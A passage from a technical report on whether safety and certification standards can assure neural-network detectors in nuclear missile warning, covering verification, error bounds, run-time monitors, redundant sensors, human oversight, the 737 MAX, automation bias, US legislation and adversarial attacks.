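Nobody has a table like this for perception. A runway might cover thousands of pixels, and their values change with the light, the weather, the camera and the viewing angle. People can recognise a runway and label examples, but they can't write down which combinations of pixel values count as one. The same is true of a missile launch in an infrared image.

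Engineers could still specify parts of the detector's behaviour. For example, they could require a low score for any hot spot that stays in exactly the same place for five minutes, and a solver could try to prove that the network complies. That property would cover many fires, but not a glint that appears to move. If engineers could write enough properties to separate every launch from every harmless event, they could use those properties as the detector and would not need a neural network.

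Engineers can get around this problem by verifying the network together with a model that generates its images. Ladner and colleagues describe a task based on a network that uses a camera to steer a taxiing aircraft. Researchers placed a second network in front of it that generates an image from four numbers: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two numbers that vary the surroundings. This lets engineers write properties about position and heading. Nine tools solved all 60 problems in this task.

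A missile warning developer could do something similar with a model that turns a rocket's burn time, brightness and acceleration into a track. A solver might then prove that the detector recognises every launch the model can generate within stated limits. That would be a big advance on testing a sample of simulated launches, but the proof would not cover any effect of hundreds of missiles rising together that the model left out.

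Brat's *Are we ready for the first EASA guidance on the use of ML in Aviation?* describes Prophecy, a NASA tool that infers likely rules from a neural network's behaviour and then tries to prove them. For a missile-warning detector, a rule might state that whenever certain neurons are on, the output is "launch". Such rules could help reviewers understand the detector, but somebody would still have to judge whether each one was right.

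### Trials with runways and other aircraft

Developers of vision systems for aircraft have relied mostly on tests because they lack a complete specification. EASA carried out two studies with Daedalean on how to assure a neural network, neither of which was an application for approval. AIN's *Joint Machine Learning and Neural Network Study Support EASA Guidance* (2021) reports that both studies contributed to the agency's first proposed guidance, which covered machine learning that assists people.

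Daedalean also worked with the FAA on a network that guides small aircraft to a runway, partly to try out the W-shaped learning assurance process. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes the network. According to Daedalean's announcement on AVweb (2022), the system identified runways in flight tests under various challenging conditions, including runways that were not in its training data. The tests on new runways are the most useful, because a network could do well on familiar ones by recognising the surroundings. However, this is the company's own account, and the "robust performance" it reports is not an error rate that an authority could compare with a requirement.

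A more recent paper, *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), examines the highest assurance level, level A, using a hypothetical system for keeping an aircraft on the runway centre line after touchdown. Neural networks estimate the aircraft's position and heading from three cameras, and an autopilot steers. The researchers, who mostly work for GE Aerospace, assumed level A to test their method on a demanding case.

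Their method uses the Overarching Properties, which the FAA and NASA are considering as an alternative to existing guidance. A developer has to argue for three of them:

- **Intent:** the specified behaviour is what people actually need.
- **Correctness:** the system does what its specification requires under foreseeable conditions.
- **Innocuity:** anything in the system that the specification does not require causes no unacceptable harm.

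This is more flexible than asking for coverage of code or a trace to each line. But the detector would probably have difficulty meeting any of the three properties. A specification that overlooked glints would not satisfy intent, and nobody has realistic data from an attack to support correctness. Innocuity would be about as hard to show as the surety rules' requirement that software do "nothing else". Paul and colleagues call their results promising but say the approach needs further work, and the report is not FAA policy.

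Applications for real products have sought lower assurance levels. Collins Aerospace's cruising-altitude adviser is at level D. PilotEye, from the avionics maker Avidyne, uses Daedalean's networks to spot other aircraft with cameras. Avidyne applied for FAA approval at the more demanding level C in December 2021, according to Future Transport News' *Artificial Intelligence for Flight Control and Situational Awareness*, which predicted that PilotEye would become the first certified cockpit application with a learned component. Nearly five years later, it is hard to find public evidence that the FAA has approved PilotEye or any other learned vision system for aircraft.

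### What a generalisation bound claims

If nobody can prove that a vision network is correct, the developer can try to limit how often it is wrong. A generalisation bound is a statement that, with some stated confidence, a network's error rate on new inputs is below a certain number. A standard version, which follows from Hoeffding's inequality, is

true error rate ≤ observed error rate + √(ln(1/*δ*) / 2*n*)

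where *n* is the number of independent test inputs and *δ* is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong.

Suppose the detector misjudges 50 of 10,000 harmless test tracks, or 0.5%. For 95% confidence, *δ* is 0.05 and the second term is about 1.2 percentage points, so the true error rate is at most 1.7%. This formula overstates the limit when errors are rare. An exact calculation from the same test gives a limit of about 0.63%. With no errors, the limit would be 0.03%, which allows three false alerts per 10,000 tracks, or three a day if the detector sees that many daily.

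Bounds that use only the training data are far looser. If the detector made no errors on a year's 3.65 million training tracks, the crude bound that counts possible sets of 8-bit weights would give a maximum error rate of 78%, which is higher than the 50% expected from flipping a coin.

If the developer could compress the network's weights to 100,000 bits, using a method chosen before training, the upper bound on the error rate would fall to 1.9%. If the developer instead set aside the same 3.65 million tracks as an independent test set, and the detector made no errors on them, the bound would be about one in 1.2 million. Test data can therefore give a tight bound even if nobody understands how the network works.

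All these bounds assume that inputs in service come from the same distribution as the test inputs. Brat accepts this for predicting how fast airliners climb, because there are plenty of records of similar flights. For identifying runways, he expects images in service to differ from the training images, and warns that assuming otherwise would lead to serious overconfidence. His team instead built test sets that differed more and more from the training data, to see how quickly performance fell.

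One of the traffic sign networks in the 2026 competition was much less accurate on signs from other countries. It was trained on German signs and classified 96.5% of German test images correctly, but only 88.2% of Belgian images and 81.5% of Chinese ones, even though the developers had removed the types of sign that Germany does not share. If the German figure came from 10,000 independent images, Hoeffding's formula would limit the error rate to 4.8%, far below the 18.5% error rate on Chinese signs.

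Even a small share of unfamiliar inputs can push the error rate well above a tight bound. If one harmless track in 1,000 came from conditions the test didn't cover, and the detector misclassified them all, the crew would see about ten false alerts a day.

Successive video frames, like successive satellite scans, are not independent. Brat's team found that if similar frames end up in both the training and test sets, the measured accuracy is much too high. The team therefore assigned whole blocks of video to one set or the other and discarded the frames at the edges of the test blocks.

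The strength of a claim about new runways depends on how many runways the developer tested, not on how many thousands of images each approach produced. If a landing system worked on 50 randomly chosen new runways, the developer could claim with 95% confidence that it would fail on no more than about 6% of others. If the missile detector recognised every launch from 12 randomly chosen sites, the corresponding limit for other sites would be 22%. Even that figure would be optimistic, because the sites where countries test missiles are not a random sample of the places from which they would launch an attack.

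## Could a conventional back-up or a second sensor carry the assurance?

Engineers who can't prove that a network is good enough can try to make the system around it safe whatever the network does. In run-time assurance, simpler software checks the network continuously, and the system switches to a back-up when a check fails. Most of the evidence then has to cover the checks and the back-up, which people can read and test in the ordinary way.

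Its best-known form is the Simplex architecture. A high-performance controller with no safety guarantee runs the system, a simple safe controller stands by, and a monitor switches between them. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed Simplex as a safe way to test complex new controllers on safety-critical systems. The safe controller doesn't have to be as capable as the high-performance one, which *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes as fundamental to the design. For example, if a network steers an aircraft along a runway, the back-up may only have to stop it.

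The standards body ASTM turned the idea into a standard, F3269, mainly for uncrewed aircraft. The 2021 version, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*, lets developers use run-time assurance instead of assuring a function during design, for functions where they may be unable to produce the evidence needed under DO-178C. The monitor, the switch and the back-up must still meet whatever design assurance level the safety assessment assigns. The back-up can be a person.

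The standard also aims to let developers upgrade the complex function after certification with few changes to the approval. That would greatly help with the example detector, because under the other rules each retrained weight file needs a new review. FAA agreement to such upgrades was still a goal in 2020, according to *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020).

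*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) calls run-time assurance the most likely near-term path to certifying advanced control systems. Its two working examples are automatic collision avoidance systems that contain no machine learning.

### Keeping a taxiing aircraft on the runway

Researchers have tested the design several times on runway taxiing. A network uses camera images to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centre line, and a controller steers accordingly.

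Cofer's team at Collins Aerospace deliberately used a badly trained network. In one demonstration, the team trained it only on images taken in the morning, then ran it at four in the afternoon. Three monitors estimated the aircraft's position without the network, using GPS, conventional image processing and inertial sensors. Conventional software picked the monitor with the most confident estimate and ordered the aircraft to slow down or halt if it was likely to stray too far. Cofer reports that the system stayed safe despite the network's defects, but gives no failure rate.

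Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021), in *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, used a monitor that had itself learned from data. They ran 500 simulations with TaxiNet, an experimental taxiing network from Boeing, and fitted a decision tree to predict when the network would fail. The first version used the weather, the time of day and the aircraft's starting position. It mostly raised alerts on clear afternoons, when the aircraft's own shadow confused the network. But in many runs the aircraft still left the runway near the 1,000-foot markers, where skid marks covered the centre line. The monitor had no information about skid marks. Once the researchers added it, the monitor switched to a stand-in for manual control, which steered the aircraft back to the centre.

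So a monitor can have the same kind of gap as the network it checks. A missile warning developer who left the sun's angle out of the detector's ODD would probably leave it out of the monitor too.

A monitor also needs a back-up that can recover from the problem. In *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024) trained a failure detector for TaxiNet and paired it with a back-up that could slow the aircraft. In simulation, the share of starting states that led the aircraft off the runway fell from about 26% to 15%. Some of the remaining failures were probably unavoidable, because an aircraft that starts too close to the edge can't turn in time. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) analyses 30 failures of a monitored driving system. The back-up took over in all 30 but could not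 recover, and in nine the monitor had also detected the problem late or not at all.

### What could a monitor check in missile warning?

A monitor for the example detector could use ordinary, readable code to answer several useful questions.

| Question | Possible rule | Can readable code answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Is the sensor healthy? | Readings of a known reference source are correct, and measurements arrive in order | Yes |
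| Does the alert come from real data? | Every alert matches a track from a live satellite | Yes |
| Could a rocket move like this? | Speed and acceleration stay within physical limits | Yes |
| Is the track unlike the training data? | Brightness, duration and other properties stay within the ranges in the data | Yes, but the ranges are only as good as the data |
| Is this plausible track a missile? | None known | No |

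The second rule could have stopped NORAD's false alarm of June 1980, when command posts received warnings that matched no sensor data. The third rule would reject many fires. A rocket that gains 10 metres per second every second travels 18 kilometres in its first minute, so a satellite with a side-on view should detect its movement. But waiting for that movement would delay a real warning by up to a minute, and some glints also move.

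Checks for unfamiliar inputs are less straightforward because they also flag some ordinary inputs. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) describes one built for a network that finds runways in images. It measures four properties of each image, including brightness and the number of edges, and flags the image if any of them is extreme compared with the training data. Suppose a similar check on missile tracks used four independent properties, and 1% of ordinary tracks fell outside the normal range for each. The check would flag 1 − 0.99<sup>4</sup>, or 3.9%, of ordinary tracks. With 10,000 ordinary, harmless tracks a day, that is about 390 false flags. Wider ranges would produce fewer flags but let more unfamiliar tracks through.

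Dario and colleagues also point out that networks can fail on inputs that resemble their training data. Monitors can look for such failures in the network's internal values or its confidence. But TR 5469, the international report on AI in safety functions, warns that classifiers often give wrong answers confidently. The score of 0.97 for the glint would be one such answer.

This leaves the last question in the table, which the detector itself is meant to answer. If a simple rule could answer it, the network would be unnecessary. TR 5469 similarly notes that if the limits on an AI system's output are too tight, the system just behaves like the limiter and the AI adds nothing. A second network could check the first, but it would need to be assured too.

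Cofer asked whether monitors and back-ups can be simpler than the learned component. They can for taxiing, because GPS measures the aircraft's position without interpreting an image, and stopping is usually safe. But missile warning has no output that is always safe, and the best available back-up might be the conventional software that the detector was meant to improve on. Whenever the monitor noticed a problem and switched to that software, the crew would get roughly the performance it had before the detector was added. This would be a real benefit, but it would not help with a false launch convincing enough to pass every check.

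### Two channels in numbers

A radar is the nearest equivalent to the taxiing aircraft's GPS. The warning system could run both channels and combine their outputs instead of switching between them.

Suppose, for illustration, that each channel raises a false alarm on one harmless event in 1,000 and misses one launch in 50. If the channels fail independently and the system requires both to agree before it raises an alarm, it will raise a false alarm on one harmless event in a million (0.001 × 0.001). But it will also miss a launch whenever either channel does, which is about one launch in 25 (1 − 0.98<sup>2</sup> = 0.0396).

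If the system instead accepts a report from either channel, it misses a launch only when both channels do, with probability 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.0004. But the probability of a false alarm roughly doubles, to 0.002.

Now suppose that 10% of each channel's failures have a cause that affects both. The probability that both raise a false alarm is the shared part plus the chance that the remaining failures coincide:

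0.1 × 0.001 + (0.9 × 0.001)<sup>2</sup> ≈ 0.0001

| Rule | False alarms, independent | Misses, independent | False alarms, 10% shared | Misses, 10% shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One channel alone | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.02 |
| Both must agree | 0.000001 | 0.0396 | 0.0001 | 0.0377 |
| Either is enough | 0.002 | 0.0004 | 0.0019 | 0.0023 |

With 10,000 harmless events a day, one channel would raise ten false alarms a day. Two channels that had to agree would raise one every hundred days if they failed independently. If they shared 10% of their failures, they would raise about one a day, which is a hundred times as many. Even if they shared only 1%, they would raise eleven times as many false alarms as independent channels.

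Shared failures slightly reduce the type of error that each rule makes more common, because fewer failures then occur in one channel alone. Under the "both must agree" rule, misses fall from 0.0396 to 0.0377, which hardly makes up for a hundredfold increase in false alarms.

A system that misses 4% of missiles would still detect about 96 in an attack with 100, enough to trigger a warning. But whatever hid one missile from the system could hide all of them. Requiring a radar to confirm the attack also delays the warning until the radar can detect a missile.

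### How two sensors can become one

Infrared satellites and radars work well together because few things fool both. Sunlight glinting off a cloud can look like a missile to the satellite, but the radar won't detect one there. Debris that looks like a missile on radar has no burning motor for the satellite to detect. Both will correctly detect a rocket carrying a satellite into orbit, so their agreement doesn't prove that a launch is an attack. Machine learning could make their errors somewhat less independent, even if the sensors themselves don't change.

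Suppose the radar also gets a neural network. Nobody has recordings of a large attack, so the developers of both networks would need simulated ones, perhaps from the same simulator. If that simulator only produced missiles on high, arching trajectories, both networks might give low scores to missiles that flew unusually low. The sensors would still rely on different physics, but their networks would share a flaw that came from the simulator.

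Labels can create a similar link. If analysts used the infrared system's reports to decide which radar tracks to label as missiles, the radar network would learn to reproduce the infrared system's mistakes.

The channels can also influence each other in operation. Suppose an infrared alert makes the radar software lower its detection threshold in the part of the sky where the missile should appear. This would help the radar find a faint target sooner. But if the lower threshold raises the radar's false alarm probability from 0.001 to 0.05, the chance that both channels report a false launch rises from one in a million to one in 20,000.

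Fusion software, which combines data from several sensors, could remove the separation. A single network that took in both infrared and radar measurements might be more accurate than two separate ones, but it would have one weight file and produce one score, so the two-channel calculation would no longer apply. It might also learn to rely almost entirely on the infrared data, if those were enough to get the training examples right. Its score would then look to the crew like confirmation by two sensors, although the radar had contributed almost nothing. Testers could check for this by pairing the infrared track of a real launch with radar data that show an empty sky and seeing whether the score drops.

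This concern applies to the tool that the Defense Innovation Unit is seeking, which would merge radar and satellite data into one picture. An error in such software would affect the result after the sensors had collected their data, as NORAD's faulty circuit did in 1980. A crew that saw only the merged picture could not check it against the sensors.

Engineers have ways to keep redundant components independent. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that duplicating learned components leaves them open to correlated faults, and favours using different algorithms or kinds of sensor. TR 5469 suggests separate teams, training data, labelling rules and hardware, much as nuclear regulators look for anything that redundant channels share. It also suggests using simulation to show that redundant networks do not fail together. That test could be falsely reassuring if it used the same simulator as the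 training, because neither network would face the kind of attack that the simulator left out.

The missile warning developer could also keep the two detectors separate and combine their results with a few lines of conventional code. That code could easily be assured under DO-178C, and the crew could see each sensor's result. The developer would still have to show how often the detectors fail together.

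That might be possible for false alarms. Showing with 95% confidence that both channels are wrong on at most one harmless event in a million would take about three million independent events without a joint error. At 10,000 events a day, the system would record three million in 300 days, but collecting that many that were close to independent would take much longer. The "either is enough" rule was supposed to reduce the probability of a miss to 0.0004. To confirm that, the developer would need about 7,500 independent launches within view of both sensors, with at least one sensor detecting each launch. The launches would also have to resemble those in a real attack.

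## How much assurance does a warning need if humans make the decision?

The example detector only advises the crew and can't launch anything. The crew's report then goes through a command centre and senior officers. A developer could reasonably argue that a mistake by the detector would waste a few minutes of these people's time, so the detector should get a low grade, perhaps aviation's level D.

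There is some historical evidence that people catch false warnings. In the 18 months to mid-1980, the US held 147 conferences on possible threats to North America, and none led to the conference that includes the president. By the usual rule for trials with no failures, people were passing at most about 2% of such reports to that level. Petrov also rejected the Soviet false alarm of 1983. But the 147 cases were not independent, and they are weak evidence about how crews would treat a report that a neural network has already scored at 0.97.

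### Three ways to grade advice

In aviation, the assurance grade depends on the worst effect a failure could have. Engineers work this out by following two SAE documents, ARP4754B on developing aircraft systems and ARP4761A on assessing their safety. They may assume that pilots will respond to a failure if the pilots can recognise it, have time to act and need no exceptional skill.

A display can get the highest assurance grade even though it controls nothing. FAA guidance treats a false horizon on both pilots' main displays as potentially catastrophic, because pilots in cloud would follow it into the ground.

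For the example detector, a missing score is easy to notice, and the crew can go back to the raw measurements, so an assessor might call that failure minor. A false score of 0.97 gives no sign that anything is wrong. If the assessor assumes that people will reject it, the main effect is extra work, and level D or C is enough. If people might believe it, the effect is catastrophic and the detector needs level A.

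The US Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E* sets out system safety practice for any of the department's systems, so it can cover missile warning, which the nuclear surety rules barely address. It sorts software into five categories by how much control the software has. According to LDRA, a company that sells software testing tools, the category and the severity of the worst accident together determine the minimum safety work. The table lists that work for software that could contribute to a catastrophe.

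| Category | What the software does | What developers must analyse, besides safety testing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Acts with no opportunity for anyone to intervene safely | Requirements, architecture, design and code |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Acts but leaves time for independent safeguards, or displays information that demands an immediate, predetermined response | Requirements, architecture, design and code |
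| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that something else must complete, or informs critical decisions, with several independent safeguards | Requirements, architecture and design |
| 4. Influential | Informs decisions, but nobody has to act to avoid an accident | Requirements and architecture |
| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls anything hazardous nor provides safety information | Nothing |

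So a display that demands an immediate, predetermined response ranks above one that only informs. A missed launch could leave the country without warning, so a developer couldn't justify category 4 by arguing that a false alarm does no harm if everyone ignores it. The argument is weak even for false alarms, because the crew can't just ignore an alert and has to reject it within minutes.

Category 3 would fit if the system had several independent ways to catch a mistake. Radar is one, but until it can detect the missile, the crew has only infrared data. In those minutes, the crew must validate the event and report it by a set procedure, which looks much like an immediate, predetermined response. The detector's alert goes to the crew, not to the president, whose decision is not predetermined. Category 2 therefore seems the safer reading for the first few minutes. It requires the same analysis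 as fully autonomous software, including code analysis, which could again get no further than the weight file.

EASA classifies AI by how much authority it has. At level 1, people make every decision and carry out every action. Level 1A AI augments what a person can do, and level 1B AI helps a person make decisions and choose actions. At level 2, the AI can also select and carry out actions while a person oversees and can override it. At level 3, the AI has full authority, under remote monitoring (3A) or with no user involved (3B). The example detector is probably 1A, because it interprets measurements and doesn't recommend a response.

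The AI level reflects how much authority the system has, while EASA sets the assurance level separately, according to how critical the task is. Even a level 1A system could therefore need assurance level A, and EASA does not yet accept learned components at that level. EASA also expects an AI system to give its users understandable explanations at the right time. A crew with two minutes to report could perhaps use a note that the hot spot has not moved, but probably not a map of which neurons were active.

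### The usual credit for an operator

Chemical engineers face a similar question when a plant's safety depends on someone answering an alarm. In layer of protection analysis, they estimate how often a dangerous event starts and multiply by the probability that each independent safeguard fails. They usually assume an operator will fail to respond correctly to an alarm with a probability of 0.1, so they let the operator's response reduce the estimated accident rate by a factor of ten at most. Even that requires a clear alarm, a simple written procedure, a trained operator and enough time. The Center for Chemical Process Safety's handbook on the method (2001) gives failure probabilities from 0.1 to 1 for simple actions with ten minutes to respond. British nuclear regulators generally expect a reactor's safety systems to need no human help for the first 30 minutes, which is about the flight time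 of an intercontinental missile.

The example detector raises a false alert every ten days, about 400 times too often for SIL 1. If the crew rejected nine out of ten, one would still get through every hundred days, about 40 times too often.

A developer might claim that the crew, the command centre and the senior officers would each catch nine in ten of the false alerts that reach them. If the system raised a false alert every ten days, one would then get past all three groups every 10,000 days, or 27 years. This calculation assumes that the groups make mistakes independently, but they all judge the same track and may know the score the system gave it. If 2% of false alerts were convincing enough to fool everyone, one would get through about every 500 days.

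The figure of 0.1 is also for a different task. The plant operator responds to a true alarm, for example by closing a valve. Working out whether an alarm is true, as the warning crew must, is harder, so the plant figure may not apply to them at all.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX shows what can happen when a grade rests on an untested assumption about people. Its engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. In the first design, MCAS activated only when both the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) and the g-force were high, and it could move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees. Boeing later extended MCAS to lower speeds, where it relied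 on the angle of attack alone and could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees. MCAS took the angle from one of the aircraft's two sensors.

Boeing classified an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". A "catastrophic" classification would have ruled out a design in which one failed sensor could cause the accident.

The classification was based on the assumption that pilots would notice the movement and begin to counter it within about four seconds, using a switch on the control column. If the movement continued, they were expected to recognise a runaway stabiliser, a failure they had trained for, and turn off its electric motor. Boeing also assumed that they would cancel each movement, so repeated activations would not add up. The pilots' manual did not explain MCAS, because Boeing had asked the FAA for permission to omit it.

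On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight. The crew, with a third pilot in the cockpit, eventually turned off the stabiliser motor and landed safely. The next day the same aircraft took off with a different crew and the same fault. MCAS activated more than 20 times, and the captain kept counteracting it until he handed control to the first officer. The aircraft crashed shortly afterwards, killing 189 people.

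On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew faced the same failure. By then Boeing had told airlines which procedure to use, and the crew turned off the motor. But the engines were still at take-off power, and the plane was flying too fast for the pilots to move the stabiliser by hand. They turned the motor back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and 157 people died.

The US National Transportation Safety Board examined Boeing's assumptions in September 2019. Boeing had tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the stabiliser, without simulating the failed sensor that would cause the movement. The real failure also shook the captain's control column to warn of a stall and set off warnings about airspeed and altitude. The pilots had to find the cause among several alarms, some of them false. The board recommended that manufacturers consider every alert a failure could produce when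 they estimate how pilots will react.

The House of Representatives' transport committee said in its final report of September 2020 that a Boeing test pilot in a 2012 simulator session took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who knew about this were authorised to act on the FAA's behalf, but the FAA did not learn of it. US law lets the agency delegate much of its certification work to a manufacturer's own staff, and it had done so for much of the work on the 737 MAX. A review by ten aviation authorities found that the FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments, through separate groups, so its staff had difficulty recognising how important the system had become.

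Boeing treated its assumption about pilots as true of nearly all crews. The assumption had some basis, since one crew did save its aircraft, but it was true only of some crews on some days. The low grade then made it easier to accept a single sensor and meant the assumption received less scrutiny.

A missile warning developer could test the equivalent assumption directly. By the rule for failure-free trials, supporting a crew credit of ten would take about 30 realistic false alerts, all correctly rejected, and a credit of 100 would take about 300. To avoid Boeing's mistake, the exercise would have to include everything a real glint would produce, such as the high score and the calls from other command posts. The results would still overstate the crews' reliability if they knew it was an exercise, and hiding that from them would be dangerous.

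### Trusting the machine too much, or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice instead of checking other evidence. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave 80 students a simulated flying task and gave half of them a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, students with the aid noticed the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without the aid. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time, although their instruments contradicted it.

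Experience only partly protects people from being misled by a computer's mistakes. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The most experienced group was right 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. The task is fairly close to a warning crew's, because both involve judging an ambiguous image that a computer has already labelled.

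Two recent studies used military scenarios, though the participants weren't warning crews. Horowitz and Kahn (2024) had 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from people or AI. Those who knew least about AI tended to distrust it, those who knew a little tended to trust it too much, and those who knew more were better calibrated. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook and colleagues asked people to identify targets for a simulated drone strike, then gave them a robot's opinion, which was random. When the robot disagreed, most people changed their answer, and accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%. They did this even though they had already committed to an answer, so hiding the detector's score until the crew has made a judgement might be a weaker safeguard than its designers hoped.

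People also ignore alarms they have learned to distrust. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) varied the share of alarms that were real and found that about 90% of participants responded roughly in proportion, so if a quarter of the alarms were real, they answered about a quarter of all alarms. But Wickens and colleagues (2009) studied nearly 500 collision alerts at US air traffic control centres, almost half of them false, and did not find that controllers at centres with more false alerts ignored more alerts. The controllers could see the aircraft on their own screens, which a warning crew can't do with a missile.

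A crew would have good reason to distrust the example detector. If an attack happened once a century and a false alert every ten days, only about one alert in 3,650 would be real. If a developer cut false alerts to one every ten years, most crew members would never see one, and those who did would have good reason to believe it. A better detector can therefore make the crew a weaker safeguard, so an assessor should not reuse a crew credit measured with the old detector.

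### What US law requires

Congress addressed AI in nuclear systems in section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025. The Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* quotes the section's central statement, that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". The section also mentions validating communications from command authorities, which are outgoing orders, but it sets no standard for incoming warnings. AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* records that the section's title calls it a "sense of Congress", which usually means an opinion and not an enforceable duty.

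If a president ordered a launch because of a false alarm and officers carried out the order by hand, they would meet the requirement for positive human actions. Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the section, says in its statement *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that the policy allows AI in early warning as long as people keep the final authority.

Senator Ed Markey had proposed broader wording in an amendment printed in the Congressional Record (2024). It would have kept a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions on nuclear use. The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review had used nearly the same words. "Informing" would naturally include missile warning. But the crew member who reads the detector's score is already a human in the loop, so even this wording would not require the score to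 be accurate.

Congress may soon go further on launch decisions. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence act would prohibit the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. This would not affect the example detector, which makes no launch decision. The draft would also create a repository of failures and near misses involving military AI, which would help assessors estimate how often people catch a machine's mistakes. The draft largely follows a bill that, according to the Office of Senator Coons' *RAIDA One Pager* (2026), would scale human oversight to risk and require that operators can detect unintended behaviour and switch a system off.

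Two other bills from June 2026 come closer to addressing the quality of information. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's would require named decision-makers with a practical ability to override AI in "high-consequence decisions". Small Wars Journal's *Gillibrand Bill Puts a Human in the Loop* (2026) lists nuclear targeting among these decisions, but not missile warning. Senator Adam Schiff's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), would require systems to tell their operators, in nearly real time, about "the quality and sufficiency of the data inputs relied upon". That would be an excellent requirement for the detector, which could then warn the crew that it had never been trained on tracks from such a shallow viewing angle. But the bill applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems.

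None of these proposals had become law by mid-November 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), a law firm's briefing, reports that the House had passed its version of the 2027 defence act, the full Senate had not taken up its own, and both bills would expire on 3 January 2027 unless Congress agreed on a final text. For early warning itself, the Senate's version of the 2026 act would have required faster work on an AI platform to detect threats and provide early warning for missile defence, but the final act left this provision out, according to GovWin IQ's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?*

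## Do the standards hold up when an adversary is trying to fool the sensors?

Every failure rate so far rests on the assumption that nobody is trying to cause the failure. That is reasonable for clouds and fires, but a government planning an attack might study the detector to find a way to delay the warning, which would leave the other side less time to respond. Someone else might want to cause a false alarm.

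### One error in 10,000

Suppose the example detector misses one launch in 10,000 when testers draw launches at random from its operational design domain (ODD). That rate is on the boundary between SIL 3 and SIL 4. An opponent with a copy of the detector could run simulated launches through it until it missed one. At a tenth of a second per track, this would take about 17 minutes on average. If the opponent could reproduce that launch closely enough, the frozen model would miss it every time. The one-in-10,000 rate would still be correct for launches drawn at random.

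Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, call the simplest version of this a "test set attack". The attacker alters nothing and hopes the system will get an ordinary example wrong. They also cite an experiment on an artificial data set in which a powerful attacker could reliably find errors, even though the network was wrong on fewer than one random input in 100 million. That error rate is less than a thousandth of the strictest limit for SIL 4. Nobody had shown an equally tight link between error rate and vulnerability for real images, so the result may not carry over to the detector.

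Ian Goodfellow and his four co-authors on the paper disagree about how much the error rate matters. Most of them expect a system with fewer errors to be harder to attack. Goodfellow argues that the volume of errors is usually irrelevant to security, and that it matters more whether attackers can find the errors easily, repeat them, and use them against other models. If he is right, a developer who cut the detector's misses to one in 100,000 might gain nothing against an opponent. The opponent might not need a copy of the detector, because a network trained on similar data could make some of the same mistakes.

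Certification also gives the opponent a timing advantage. Gilmer and colleagues note that a defender does much better if the attacker has to move first, because the defender can then collect examples of the attack and retrain, as spam filters do. A certified detector can't change until an authority approves a new version, so an opponent has months or years to study it, and the developer may never get to learn from a first attack.

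### Security rules for computers and data links

IEC 61508 leaves most of this subject to other standards. According to *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016*, developers must consider malevolent action when they identify hazards. If an attack is reasonably foreseeable, they should analyse the threats and then the system's vulnerabilities, using guidance from the IEC 62443 series of standards. The chapter concludes that IEC 61508 requires no specific action to improve security. It compares the relevant clauses with weaknesses that Chatham House recorded at nuclear power plants in 2015, such as staff charging phones from control room computers, and finds that the clauses would not eliminate any of them.

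IEC 62443 covers the security of industrial control systems. Its four security levels resemble safety integrity levels, but they are based on the capability of the attacker rather than the probability of failure. They range from protection against someone who causes harm casually or by accident to protection against a highly motivated group with sophisticated methods and extensive resources.

Specialists have written several documents to connect the two series. BSI's *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* describes guidance on applying them together. iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery* (2023) describes a specification focused on deliberate malicious acts that excludes physical tampering, such as rewiring a control system. According to BSI, the draft ISO/IEC TS 22440 series on AI in safety functions offers only "general considerations" about security threats.

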